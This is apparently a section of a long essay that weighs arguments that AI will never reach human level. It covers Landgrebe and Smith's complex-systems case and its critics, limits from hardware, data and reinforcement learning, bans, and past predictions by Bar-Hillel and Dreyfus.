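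Their point about stable functions is less convincing. When people answer the same question differently on different occasions, it is often because something has happened in between, and a program's input can include that. A language model, for instance, takes the whole conversation so far as its input, so it can respond to the same words differently at different points. Some changes in the world will not show up in the input, but a person with the same information would miss them too.

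Landgrebe and Smith accept that a network's capacity to represent functions is not the limiting factor. The remaining question is whether training can find a good enough network, and the theorem does not support either side on this.

### Does AI need a model of the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith's colleague at Buffalo, the computer scientist William Rapaport, objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they require engineers to emulate human intelligence when simulating it would be enough. Emulation reproduces how a system works internally, while simulation needs only to produce the same results. A pocket calculator simulates a child doing multiplication, and it would be no better at multiplying if it emulated the child's brain. Human abilities vary a great deal, and an AGI needs only to come within their range. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who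 argue that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. They may be right that emulation is impossible, but simulation could still work, as rockets did for reaching the moon.

Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that they had never assumed a perfect emulation was necessary. They said nobody understands how even a parrot deals with a new problem while foraging, so nobody knows how to emulate its intelligence at any level of precision. They added that engineers can build a device to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts what the device will do.

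This answers the charge of perfectionism, but it doesn't deal with machines that work differently from brains. The claim about engineering is also doubtful, and the same 2024 reply contains evidence against it. Landgrebe and Smith say that no mathematical model exists for how friction slows a car tyre, and that machines need not be tested mathematically. They also describe how AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, was designed as "like alchemy", because its designers tried different arrangements until one worked. If people can make tyres and AlphaFold partly by trial and error, the lack of a complete model does not show that they can't make an AGI that way. Developers of language models already choose a training method without being able to predict everything the trained model will do, and they test the model to find out.

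Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Landgrebe and Smith take their definition from the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an animal acts intelligently when it suddenly responds appropriately to a new situation without trial and error. They say that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is more *capable* at Go but no more intelligent, because it cannot solve problems of a kind it has not met before. AlphaGo can only play Go, but a machine that was more capable than people at nearly everything would be an AGI under the definition in Landgrebe and Smith's own book, which includes any AI that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do.

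### How people cope with an unpredictable world

People also have only a limited past to learn from and face the same unpredictable world, yet they act competently, so these conditions alone shouldn't prevent machines from doing the same.

Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, poses a dilemma for Landgrebe and Smith's claim that humans cope with complex systems. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of those systems, then humans don't cope, as hurricanes and stock market crashes show. If it means something less demanding, approximate models may be enough, and computers can run those. Simon notes that imperfect computer models are probably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

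Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument Simon criticised was flawed, but denied that it was theirs. In 2026 they wrote that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. They name this ability but do not explain it. As materialists, they must accept that some physical process in the brain produces it, so at least some physical systems can cope with an unpredictable environment.

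Landgrebe and Smith can still say that brains cope because they are complex systems, whereas a computer is only a logic system. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, doubts that this distinction works. In the Game of Life, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, yet the patterns become so intricate that the only way to find out what will happen is to run the program. Training a neural network is non-ergodic, because it can settle into one set of values and never explore the rest. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs only mimic some of the output of complex systems. But for most practical purposes, the output is what matters.

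Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith ask for reliability that only a mathematical proof could provide, but no such proof exists for human drivers. A self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents than a human driver.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* makes a testable prediction that machines will fail if examiners keep renewing their tests and withhold the material from training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines cannot handle sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) that were absent from their training data. Taken literally, that claim is already false. Users constantly type sentences that nobody has written before, and language models respond sensibly to most of them. AI has also proved theorems that no one had proved before, so it cannot have copied the proofs. GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar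 games of ARC-AGI-3, at least when it could keep its hidden reasoning. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that games and theorems have fixed rules and real life doesn't, but they would then need to say in advance how new a situation must be before every machine fails.

### Impossible or just very difficult?

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith sometimes use "cannot" to mean that no known mathematics can model a complex system well enough, and sometimes to mean that no mathematics ever could. Most of their evidence supports the weaker claim, and they often refer to "existing" or "known" methods, but only the stronger claim would make AGI impossible.

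In 1936, Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this theorem as an example of the kind of impossibility they have in mind, but, as Rapaport observes, they offer no comparable proof. Instead, they appeal to the opinions of physicists such as Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman that no sufficiently radical advance in mathematics will happen. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

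In their 2024 answer, Landgrebe and Smith say that human mathematical ability almost certainly has biological foundations that restrict it to describing regularities, so people will never find equations for irregular processes. This might be true, but they also hold that nobody can model the human brain, so it is hard to see how they could know what it can never do.

How far approximation can go is also an open question. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid and changed its orbit, even though the equations for several bodies pulling on one another generally have no exact solution. Simon uses this to show how good approximations can get, but he admits that NASA can't predict the weather a month ahead. Landgrebe and Smith give planners a good reason to expect that software copies of human brains will be very hard to make, and that learning systems will sometimes fail when conditions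 change. Neither problem is a reason to assume that no other design could work.

### Denning and tacit knowledge

Denning, best known for his work on computer memory, makes a different case in *Turing's Mistake* (published 2026, copyright 2027). He thinks Turing sent AI research in the wrong direction in 1950 by assuming that intelligence could exist without a body. His argument is about *tacit knowledge*, which people have but cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous, and Hubert Dreyfus used a version of it against AI.

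The publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that Denning believes machines cannot learn:

- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills, such as playing an instrument
- social and historical culture

Denning calls the obstacle in each case the representation problem. A computer can only work on data and instructions that someone or something has encoded in physical form. Denning argues that tacit knowledge is hard to encode because people cannot explain it and do not know what they would have to measure in the body to find it. A great violinist, for example, cannot tell a student how to play beautifully.

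Denning's main historical evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to give computers common sense by entering facts in a form that a program could reason with. After 40 years the database had 25 million entries, but Denning judges that this was still not enough to make expert systems (programs that apply written rules to specialist problems) as good as real experts. He concludes that much of what experts know cannot be expressed as statements.

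Cyc is good evidence for that conclusion, but most modern AI systems do not depend on people to write their knowledge down. Engineers cannot say how they themselves recognise a face, yet they can train a program to do it by giving it many labelled photographs. The program adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Subbarao Kambhampati wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2021 that AI had moved from tasks for which people have explicit knowledge to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge.

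The representation problem therefore confuses being unable to put a skill into words with being unable to encode it at all. A trained network holds its skill as numbers, which computers can easily store and copy even though people cannot read them. Denning accepts part of this, since he expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge that humans will not understand. He also accepts that people can often encode a description of a skilled *result*, which is enough for some kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions, receives a score for each result, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that score well, without anyone explaining how to perform them.

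Robots have learned physical skills in this way. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported on a robot arm that had learned table tennis, largely by practising in simulation. It won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. It played only as well as a decent amateur, but no programmer had written down how to return a spinning ball. Robots remain clumsy at many tasks that people find easy, but this is weak evidence that they can never learn them, because such skills may just need far more practice or better hardware.

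Driving is a harder test because it also involves other people. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that machines could in principle acquire bodily skills, but not the knowledge that people pick up by belonging to a society. Cars now drive themselves in traffic among human drivers. Lowney (2026) argues in *The Rise of the Machine* that this does not really prove Dreyfus and Collins wrong, because they did identify important skills. Even so, a machine can apparently do at least some socially demanding tasks without having grown up in a society.

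Denning's strongest arguments are about culture and feelings. Much of a culture is never written down, so a language model that learns only from text will miss some of it. But this is a limit on only one method. Turing suggested educating a machine as one would a child, and Rapaport thinks an AGI might have to grow up among people, which would require a new theory of learning. Denning also says that a robot without a biological body cannot grasp how a musician feels while playing. He may well be right, but, as with Searle's Chinese room, lacking that understanding would not stop the robot from playing well.

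Denning expects networks of AI agents to cause severe problems without ever reaching human-level general intelligence. He considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

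## Could limits on hardware, data or money, or a ban, keep AI below human level?

A machine can be possible in principle and still cost too much to build. Some researchers expect AI to stall because chips, electricity, training data or money will run short, and some politicians want to stop it by law.

### Dettmers and the physics of computing

Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that people who expect AGI forget that computing is a physical process. He is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, known for methods that let large AI models run on less hardware.

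A chip has to move data to where it's needed and then do the calculation. Smaller transistors have made calculation very efficient. Moving data is harder to improve, because the resources it takes grow with the square of the distance, according to Dettmers. Processors keep data in caches, memories built into the chip. Large caches use the same technology as small ones but are slower, because signals travel further to reach them. Memory already takes up most of the chip. Engineers could easily add much more calculating power, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough for the chip to use it.

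AI developers mostly use graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations at once. Dettmers argues that GPUs stopped getting much better for their price around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements. One was to store each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 lets the same memory hold four times as many numbers, but the number of bits can be halved only twice more before reaching one.

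He combines this with a general rule that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. In a simple version, a model's performance rises with the logarithm of the computing power C that goes into it:

performance ≈ a + b log₁₀ C

If b is 5 points, each 5-point gain takes a tenfold increase in computing. While chips were rapidly getting cheaper, developers could keep increasing computing without spending exponentially more. Dettmers thinks that period is over, and in December 2025 he estimated that scaling had one or perhaps two years left. He doesn't expect new designs to prolong it, because he considers the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, close to the best that physics allows.

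Dettmers also uses a demanding definition of AGI. It has to include physical work, so a machine that could do all office work but no plumbing would not count. He expects general-purpose robots to have little impact because data from the physical world is so expensive to collect.

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that training often uses only about 20 percent of the chips' theoretical capacity, and running finished models often uses less than 10 percent. Developers had also trained the models of the time on older chips, so the newest hardware had yet to show its effect. Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but going from 20 to 100 percent would multiply useful computing by only five, which is less than a single tenfold step in the formula above.

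A reader of Dettmers's post objected that it ignores analog hardware such as memristors. Memristors can store a number and calculate with it in the same place, which would avoid much of the data movement between memory and processor. They may never compete with GPUs, but anyone arguing for a permanent limit has to account for them.

Dettmers himself gives a reason to doubt that hardware will determine whether AI reaches human level. He says that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have matched the leading models without needing many resources, and warns that better software could turn giant data centres into a liability. He also thinks AI is useful. In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026), a debate with Fu, he advised people to use AI agents or be left behind.

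### Do machines learn too slowly?

People can learn a new job with fairly little practice, while AI models need enormous numbers of examples. Some sceptics think no feasible amount of data or computing will make up for this difference.

The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that an industry now builds practice tasks to teach models to use web browsers or Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might need. He argues that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they can't. He sees the same weakness in robotics. A person with very little training can do useful work by operating an existing robot remotely, so the main thing robots lack is a better way to learn.

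The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model can get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (RL) in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token in vast amounts of text. Each token can give it up to about 16 bits of information at first, and about 3 bits once it can predict most of the text.

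Developers then use reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. The model may write 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the result carries this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A result carries at most 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds nine times in ten, the result carries 0.47 bits. So the model gets at most 1 bit from 10,000 tokens, while pretraining on the same number would provide about 30,000 bits. On tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is a hundred times wider.

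These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord accepts that they may overstate the problem, because finding out whether a proof worked can be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He guesses that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise, without the broad improvement that pretraining brought.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses charts from OpenAI to estimate how much more computing further gains would take. Giving OpenAI's o1 model 100 times as much computing to work on each problem raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 percent. Because that is roughly half the gain, going from 20 to 80 percent would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or about 10,000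 times as much reinforcement learning.

Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that a model would need 1,000 times as much thinking to match one such jump. Matching it with reinforcement learning would take twice as many tenfold increases, six instead of three, which is a millionfold increase.

Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because it began as a tiny part of the cost of training. If it adds 1 percent to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 10 percent. But once it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as high. The company xAI apparently reached that point with its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord calculates that from there, another jump the size of the step between GPT generations would take a million data centres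 like the one xAI used and five years of the world's electricity production.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure because it comes from a few points on OpenAI's charts. It also cites much smaller experiments in which one training method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase as another. If OpenAI could double its gains in the same way, the 10,000 would shrink to 100. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the cost of scoring about 27 percent fell by two-thirds in eight months. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

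Ord's calculation is a good reason to doubt that scaling up 2025-style reinforcement learning will produce human-level AI, but he doesn't argue that such AI will never arrive. In later posts, he says that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and explores the mathematics of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves AI. Dwarkesh calls himself "explosively bullish" about the long term. Both are making claims about the limits of particular methods. Children show that efficient learning is physically possible, even if nobody yet knows how to build it into a machine.

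### The pace of progress in 2026

Dettmers and Ord wrote at the end of 2025, after a slowdown in pretraining. GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this partly to a shortage of chips. Another hundredfold increase would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. Researchers had also found ways to improve their models with less compute.

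OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, shows a slowdown followed by rapid improvement. It reports the log-perplexity of the company's models, which measures how badly they predict text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. After that it fell quickly, reaching about 0.76 in the model that began to produce major results in mathematics.

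In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, calculated from these figures that the loss (another name for log-perplexity) had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible, since the test data were limited.

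METR also spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. The evidence for acceleration also depends on unreleased models. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

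Other evidence is less dramatic. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of its code changes. But in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no external tools.

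OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real jobs. He may be right, but progress can be slower than the boldest forecasts without being close to stopping.

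Hardware growth has slowed but not stopped. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, a hundredfold increase would take about five years. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms are also becoming about six times more efficient each year. If that continued, in less than three years better algorithms would have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in computing power, even if hardware stood still. But it might not continue without more hardware, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

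There may still be a ceiling, but the plateau that sceptics pointed to in 2025 is no longer good evidence for one. Funding could run out before AI development reaches physical limits, but that would more likely cause another AI winter than stop progress permanently.

### Ten probabilities multiplied together

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) combines obstacles in software, hardware and politics into one estimate. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already widely used. They name ten steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

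| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Get running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
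| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The multiplication is valid if each probability really does take the earlier successes into account. If it doesn't, the error can be huge. Suppose someone gives each of ten steps a 57.5 percent chance and multiplies. The answer is about 0.4 percent. But suppose the steps share a cause: in half of all possible futures AI research goes well and each step has a 90 percent chance, and in the other half it goes badly and each has a 25 percent chance. The overall chance of each step is still 57.5 percent, but the chance that all ten succeed is now

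½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 17 percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know about this trap. They raised their estimates for chips and power on the assumption that the world was on track for AGI, but also assumed more regulation and a greater risk of war in such a world, which lowers their final estimate. Whether they adjusted enough is a matter of judgement. If the chances of low running costs, good robots and mass production were 50, 85 and 75 percent once fast-learning AGI existed, the final estimate would be 2.9 percent. Those numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that moderate changes to a few steps would not make transformative AGI by 2043 likely.

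Events since 2023 have affected some of the steps more than others. On running costs, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. Epoch AI's estimate, which also includes better software, implies that the cost of a fixed ability falls a hundredfold in two to three years. But the best agents are expensive. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October 2026, at list prices. That is $300 an hour over an eight-hour day, although it may pay for many agents working at once.

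The expansion of chip production is under way, and progress on algorithms has been faster than many people expected. Learning on the job and cheap, capable robots are still unsolved. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far, but three and a half years is a short test. If the yearly risk is constant, avoiding derailment by war until now raises the chance of continuing to avoid it from 70 percent to about 75 percent. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra does not justify treating both software steps as certain, but even if we do, the original figures give only 1.7 percent. With the more generous hardware figures above, the result is 12 percent.

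The estimate is so low largely because it uses an unusually demanding definition of AGI. An AI that outperformed people at everything but cost $1,000 an hour would not count, though it could matter a great deal to an army or an intelligence agency. The two software steps alone, which are closer to what most people mean by AGI, have a joint probability of 24 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also say that AGI is possible and that transformative AGI is substantially more likely after 2043, so their claim is about timing.

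### From a slowdown to a permanent limit

To prove that limited resources will always keep AI below human level, someone would have to show that any human-level machine needs more computing power than anyone could ever supply. Dettmers doesn't estimate the least computing power such a machine would need. He argues that progress will become very expensive, which is a reason to expect AGI later, or not from today's kind of hardware. Chips could just as easily stop improving after they are powerful enough for human-level AI as before.

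His comparison with biology doesn't support his argument either. He says that human brains can't grow any larger because a pregnant woman's body couldn't supply the energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre had 946 megawatts for its computers, enough to power 47 million brains. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought in 2023 that computers were about 100,000 times less energy-efficient than brains. At that efficiency, the data centre could still do the work of roughly 470 brains, though it would be extremely expensive.

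The calculation suggests that energy doesn't rule out AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI is coming, because nobody knows how to write the software for those 470 brains. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they see no fundamental obstacle in the current approach that would hold AI at human level. They offer this as a working assumption, and they wrote the paper at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI.

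### Limits by choice

People could also decide to stop developing more capable AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and on its own it would not stop developers in other countries.

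Companies have proposed milder limits. In the post on perplexity, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that developers agree on a level of capability they will not pass until they can better understand and monitor their models. Developers who met that condition could continue past the limit.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. An international halt to research as well as training could have a much larger effect, but would be much harder to agree on.

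Even a worldwide ban with a 98 percent chance of surviving each year would have only a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years. Better algorithms would also make it harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a giant data centre, but if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given result would fall by a factor of nearly 8,000 in five years. A ban on research would slow that improvement but wouldn't remove the knowledge people already had.

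The claim that AI will never reach human level because we will forbid it expresses a policy goal. The goal may be a good one, but a ban needs laws, inspectors, agreements with rival countries and a plan for responding to violations. A government that assumed the ban would succeed and neglected these measures would make it more likely to fail.

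## How have past predictions of permanent limits on machines turned out?

People have predicted permanent limits on machines since the first electronic computers, and many of their predictions are now old enough to check. Three deserve a close look because the people who made them explained their reasoning in enough detail to show where they went wrong and where they didn't.

### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

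The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organised an early conference on machine translation at MIT in 1952, but by the end of the decade he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was a mistaken goal. He made his case in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) with the sentence "The box was in the pen", which comes from a very short story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it.

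"Pen" could mean a writing tool or a playpen. Anyone who knows English chooses the playpen at once, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. But the story doesn't mention sizes, so readers must already know them. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose correctly, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

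When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People work out such facts when they need them. He accepted that a machine might conceivably do the same, but nobody had a serious proposal for how.

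Bar-Hillel also thought researchers were misjudging how close they were to their goal. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settled all but four of the words, and each of those had three possible translations, only 3⁴ = 81 versions would remain. Eliminating so many versions could make the work look nearly finished, but he expected the last few words to take many times more effort than the rest.

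Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, went further and said he was now fairly certain that automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific papers. To support this, he made a rough estimate that a person needs about two hours to translate a page. If 100 scientists read a machine's version instead, and each takes 12 minutes rather than 6, they lose ten hours in total to save the translator two. He dismissed proposals for translation machines that could learn as premature at best.

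In 1960 Bar-Hillel also made a more cautious claim, that high-quality automatic translation would not arrive "in the foreseeable future". He was right about that, as machine translation remained poor for decades. The stronger claims were wrong. Language models now choose the right meaning of "pen" and can explain that a toy box wouldn't fit in a writing pen. They might have memorised this famous example, but they also cope with new sentences of the same type, so they aren't using the arbitrary rule that Bar-Hillel had in mind. It is hard to say when a program first managed this. By the late 2010s even sceptics accepted that translation had improved greatly. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), for example, Landgrebe and Smith called it a success for machine learning.

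Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down and supply rules for using it. A language model acquires much of it by learning to predict text.

His sentence about the pen is a useful test because everyone agrees on the right answer. Another of his predictions is harder to test. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up hope of a machine ever producing an acceptable translation of real literature. Machines now translate novels, but critics can still disagree about which translations are acceptable.

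### What Dreyfus said about chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined progress toward that goal in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the best-known early attack on AI, which he wrote for RAND. A program by Simon and two colleagues had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960 and had not improved since.

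Dreyfus found the same pattern elsewhere, with quick success on the easy part of a problem followed by unexpected difficulty. He compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the Moon. In 1960 the designer of a geometry program had written that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines did not do so in that time. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable system.

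Dreyfus was right about the timetables, and no computer had won the chess title by 1967. But people often misremember what he said about chess. In 1965 he wrote that no program could yet play "even amateur chess". A program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967, and the story later became a favourite example of a sceptic proved wrong. His loss didn't contradict his statement, because programs could have reached amateur level in those two years.

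Dreyfus did make a stronger claim in the report. He argued that good chess players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, helped by a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then "count out" possible moves one by one. A human considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so players can't be finding the promising area by counting.

Programmers tried to replace zeroing in with rules of thumb, which required exact definitions of words such as "danger". But whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including whether other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus therefore thought that any definition would be either crude or circular, and that programmers who kept refining their definitions would reach a limit that was "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He accepted that a computer could in theory calculate every possible game, since chess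 is finite.

He then divided intelligent activity into four areas and judged how much of each a digital computer could handle:

- **Simple association**, such as looking up words in a dictionary, was suitable for computers.
- **Simple formal problems**, such as noughts and crosses or checkers, were suitable too.
- **Complex formal problems**, such as chess, Go and difficult proofs, were "amenable to only a small extent".
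- **Everyday activity without fixed rules**, including ordinary language, was "totally intractable".

Dreyfus concluded that "the boundary is near". Machines that could deal with everyday life would have to be something other than digital computers.

On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue completed its victory over world champion Garry Kasparov. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, it could analyse 200 million moves a second. Dreyfus was right that people don't play chess this way, but he was wrong that a machine had to zero in as people do to play well. Few people remember his more accurate suggestion that a player who left the counting to a machine would be a formidable opponent. In 1998 Kasparov introduced a form of chess based on that idea.

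Digital computers can now use ordinary language too, with neural networks, which don't depend on exact definitions of words. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a new type of computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Engineers achieved much of this in software, by using a digital computer's exact arithmetic to run networks in which the meaning of a word is spread across thousands of numbers and shifts with the context. Dreyfus made a good claim about one method, programs built from explicit rules, but wrongly extended it to every program a digital computer could run.

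Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compare Dreyfus with the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth AI workshop. The Dartmouth group had far better credentials and expected significant advances in a single summer, but Dreyfus, an outsider, was much closer to the truth about the following decades. Armstrong and colleagues think he erred mainly by pushing his conclusions to extremes. They also misquote him as saying that the boundary "may be near", which makes him sound slightly more cautious than he was.

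### The 2019 claim about conversation

Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2019 that AGI is impossible because machines can never master human conversation. This was an early version of the argument they later made about the whole mind, with conversation as the thing that nobody can model mathematically. They described three "insurmountable hurdles":

- Conversation does not fit any known type of mathematical model.
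- It varies so much that there could never be enough examples to train a machine.
- Speakers leave much of their meaning unsaid, so the words alone don't contain enough information.

Part of the argument about models concerns the *Markov property*. A process has this property if the next step depends only on the present state:

P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, x₁) = P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ)

Conversation doesn't work like this when x is just the latest remark, because people can return to something they said an hour ago. But a modeller can avoid this problem by including everything said so far in the "present state", as language models do.

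Landgrebe and Smith knew about GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They pointed out that it had correctly answered only 4.1 percent of the questions in one test, which included questions such as which US state is largest by area. They also ruled out reinforcement learning, which had worked for games because a computer can score a game automatically. They saw no way to score a conversation, since it has no winner.

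OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later, in November 2022, having trained it partly by reinforcement learning. People compared the model's answers and chose the ones they preferred. A second network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the automatic score. Researchers had published the basic technique in 2017, two years before Landgrebe and Smith wrote.

They had also expected most people to quickly notice that they were talking to a machine. In an experiment published in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges exchange messages for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time.

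Landgrebe and Smith could defend themselves by pointing to their exact words. They said machines could not master dialogue "in its full generality" and accepted that programs might handle narrow tasks such as booking a haircut. Five minutes of typing leaves out much of human conversation, which includes gestures, several people talking at once and years of shared history. They could add that a chatbot has no intentions of its own, which they consider essential to using language as people do. They also sometimes limited their claim to "current mathematics".

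This defence has some merit, but it gives up most of what made the prediction interesting. No human can converse well in every culture, profession and situation either. If the real objection is that chatbots have no intentions, it is no longer about how well they perform. The 2019 paper also claimed, more specifically, that machines would not learn to speak as people do even with vastly more data than Google used for its translation system. Larger models and more data did make an enormous difference to ordinary conversation.

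ChatGPT's success does not show that AGI is possible. Landgrebe and Smith treated the ability to converse as necessary for AGI, but not sufficient. They have lost one argument for impossibility, and their later arguments about complex systems must be judged separately.

### Other predictions

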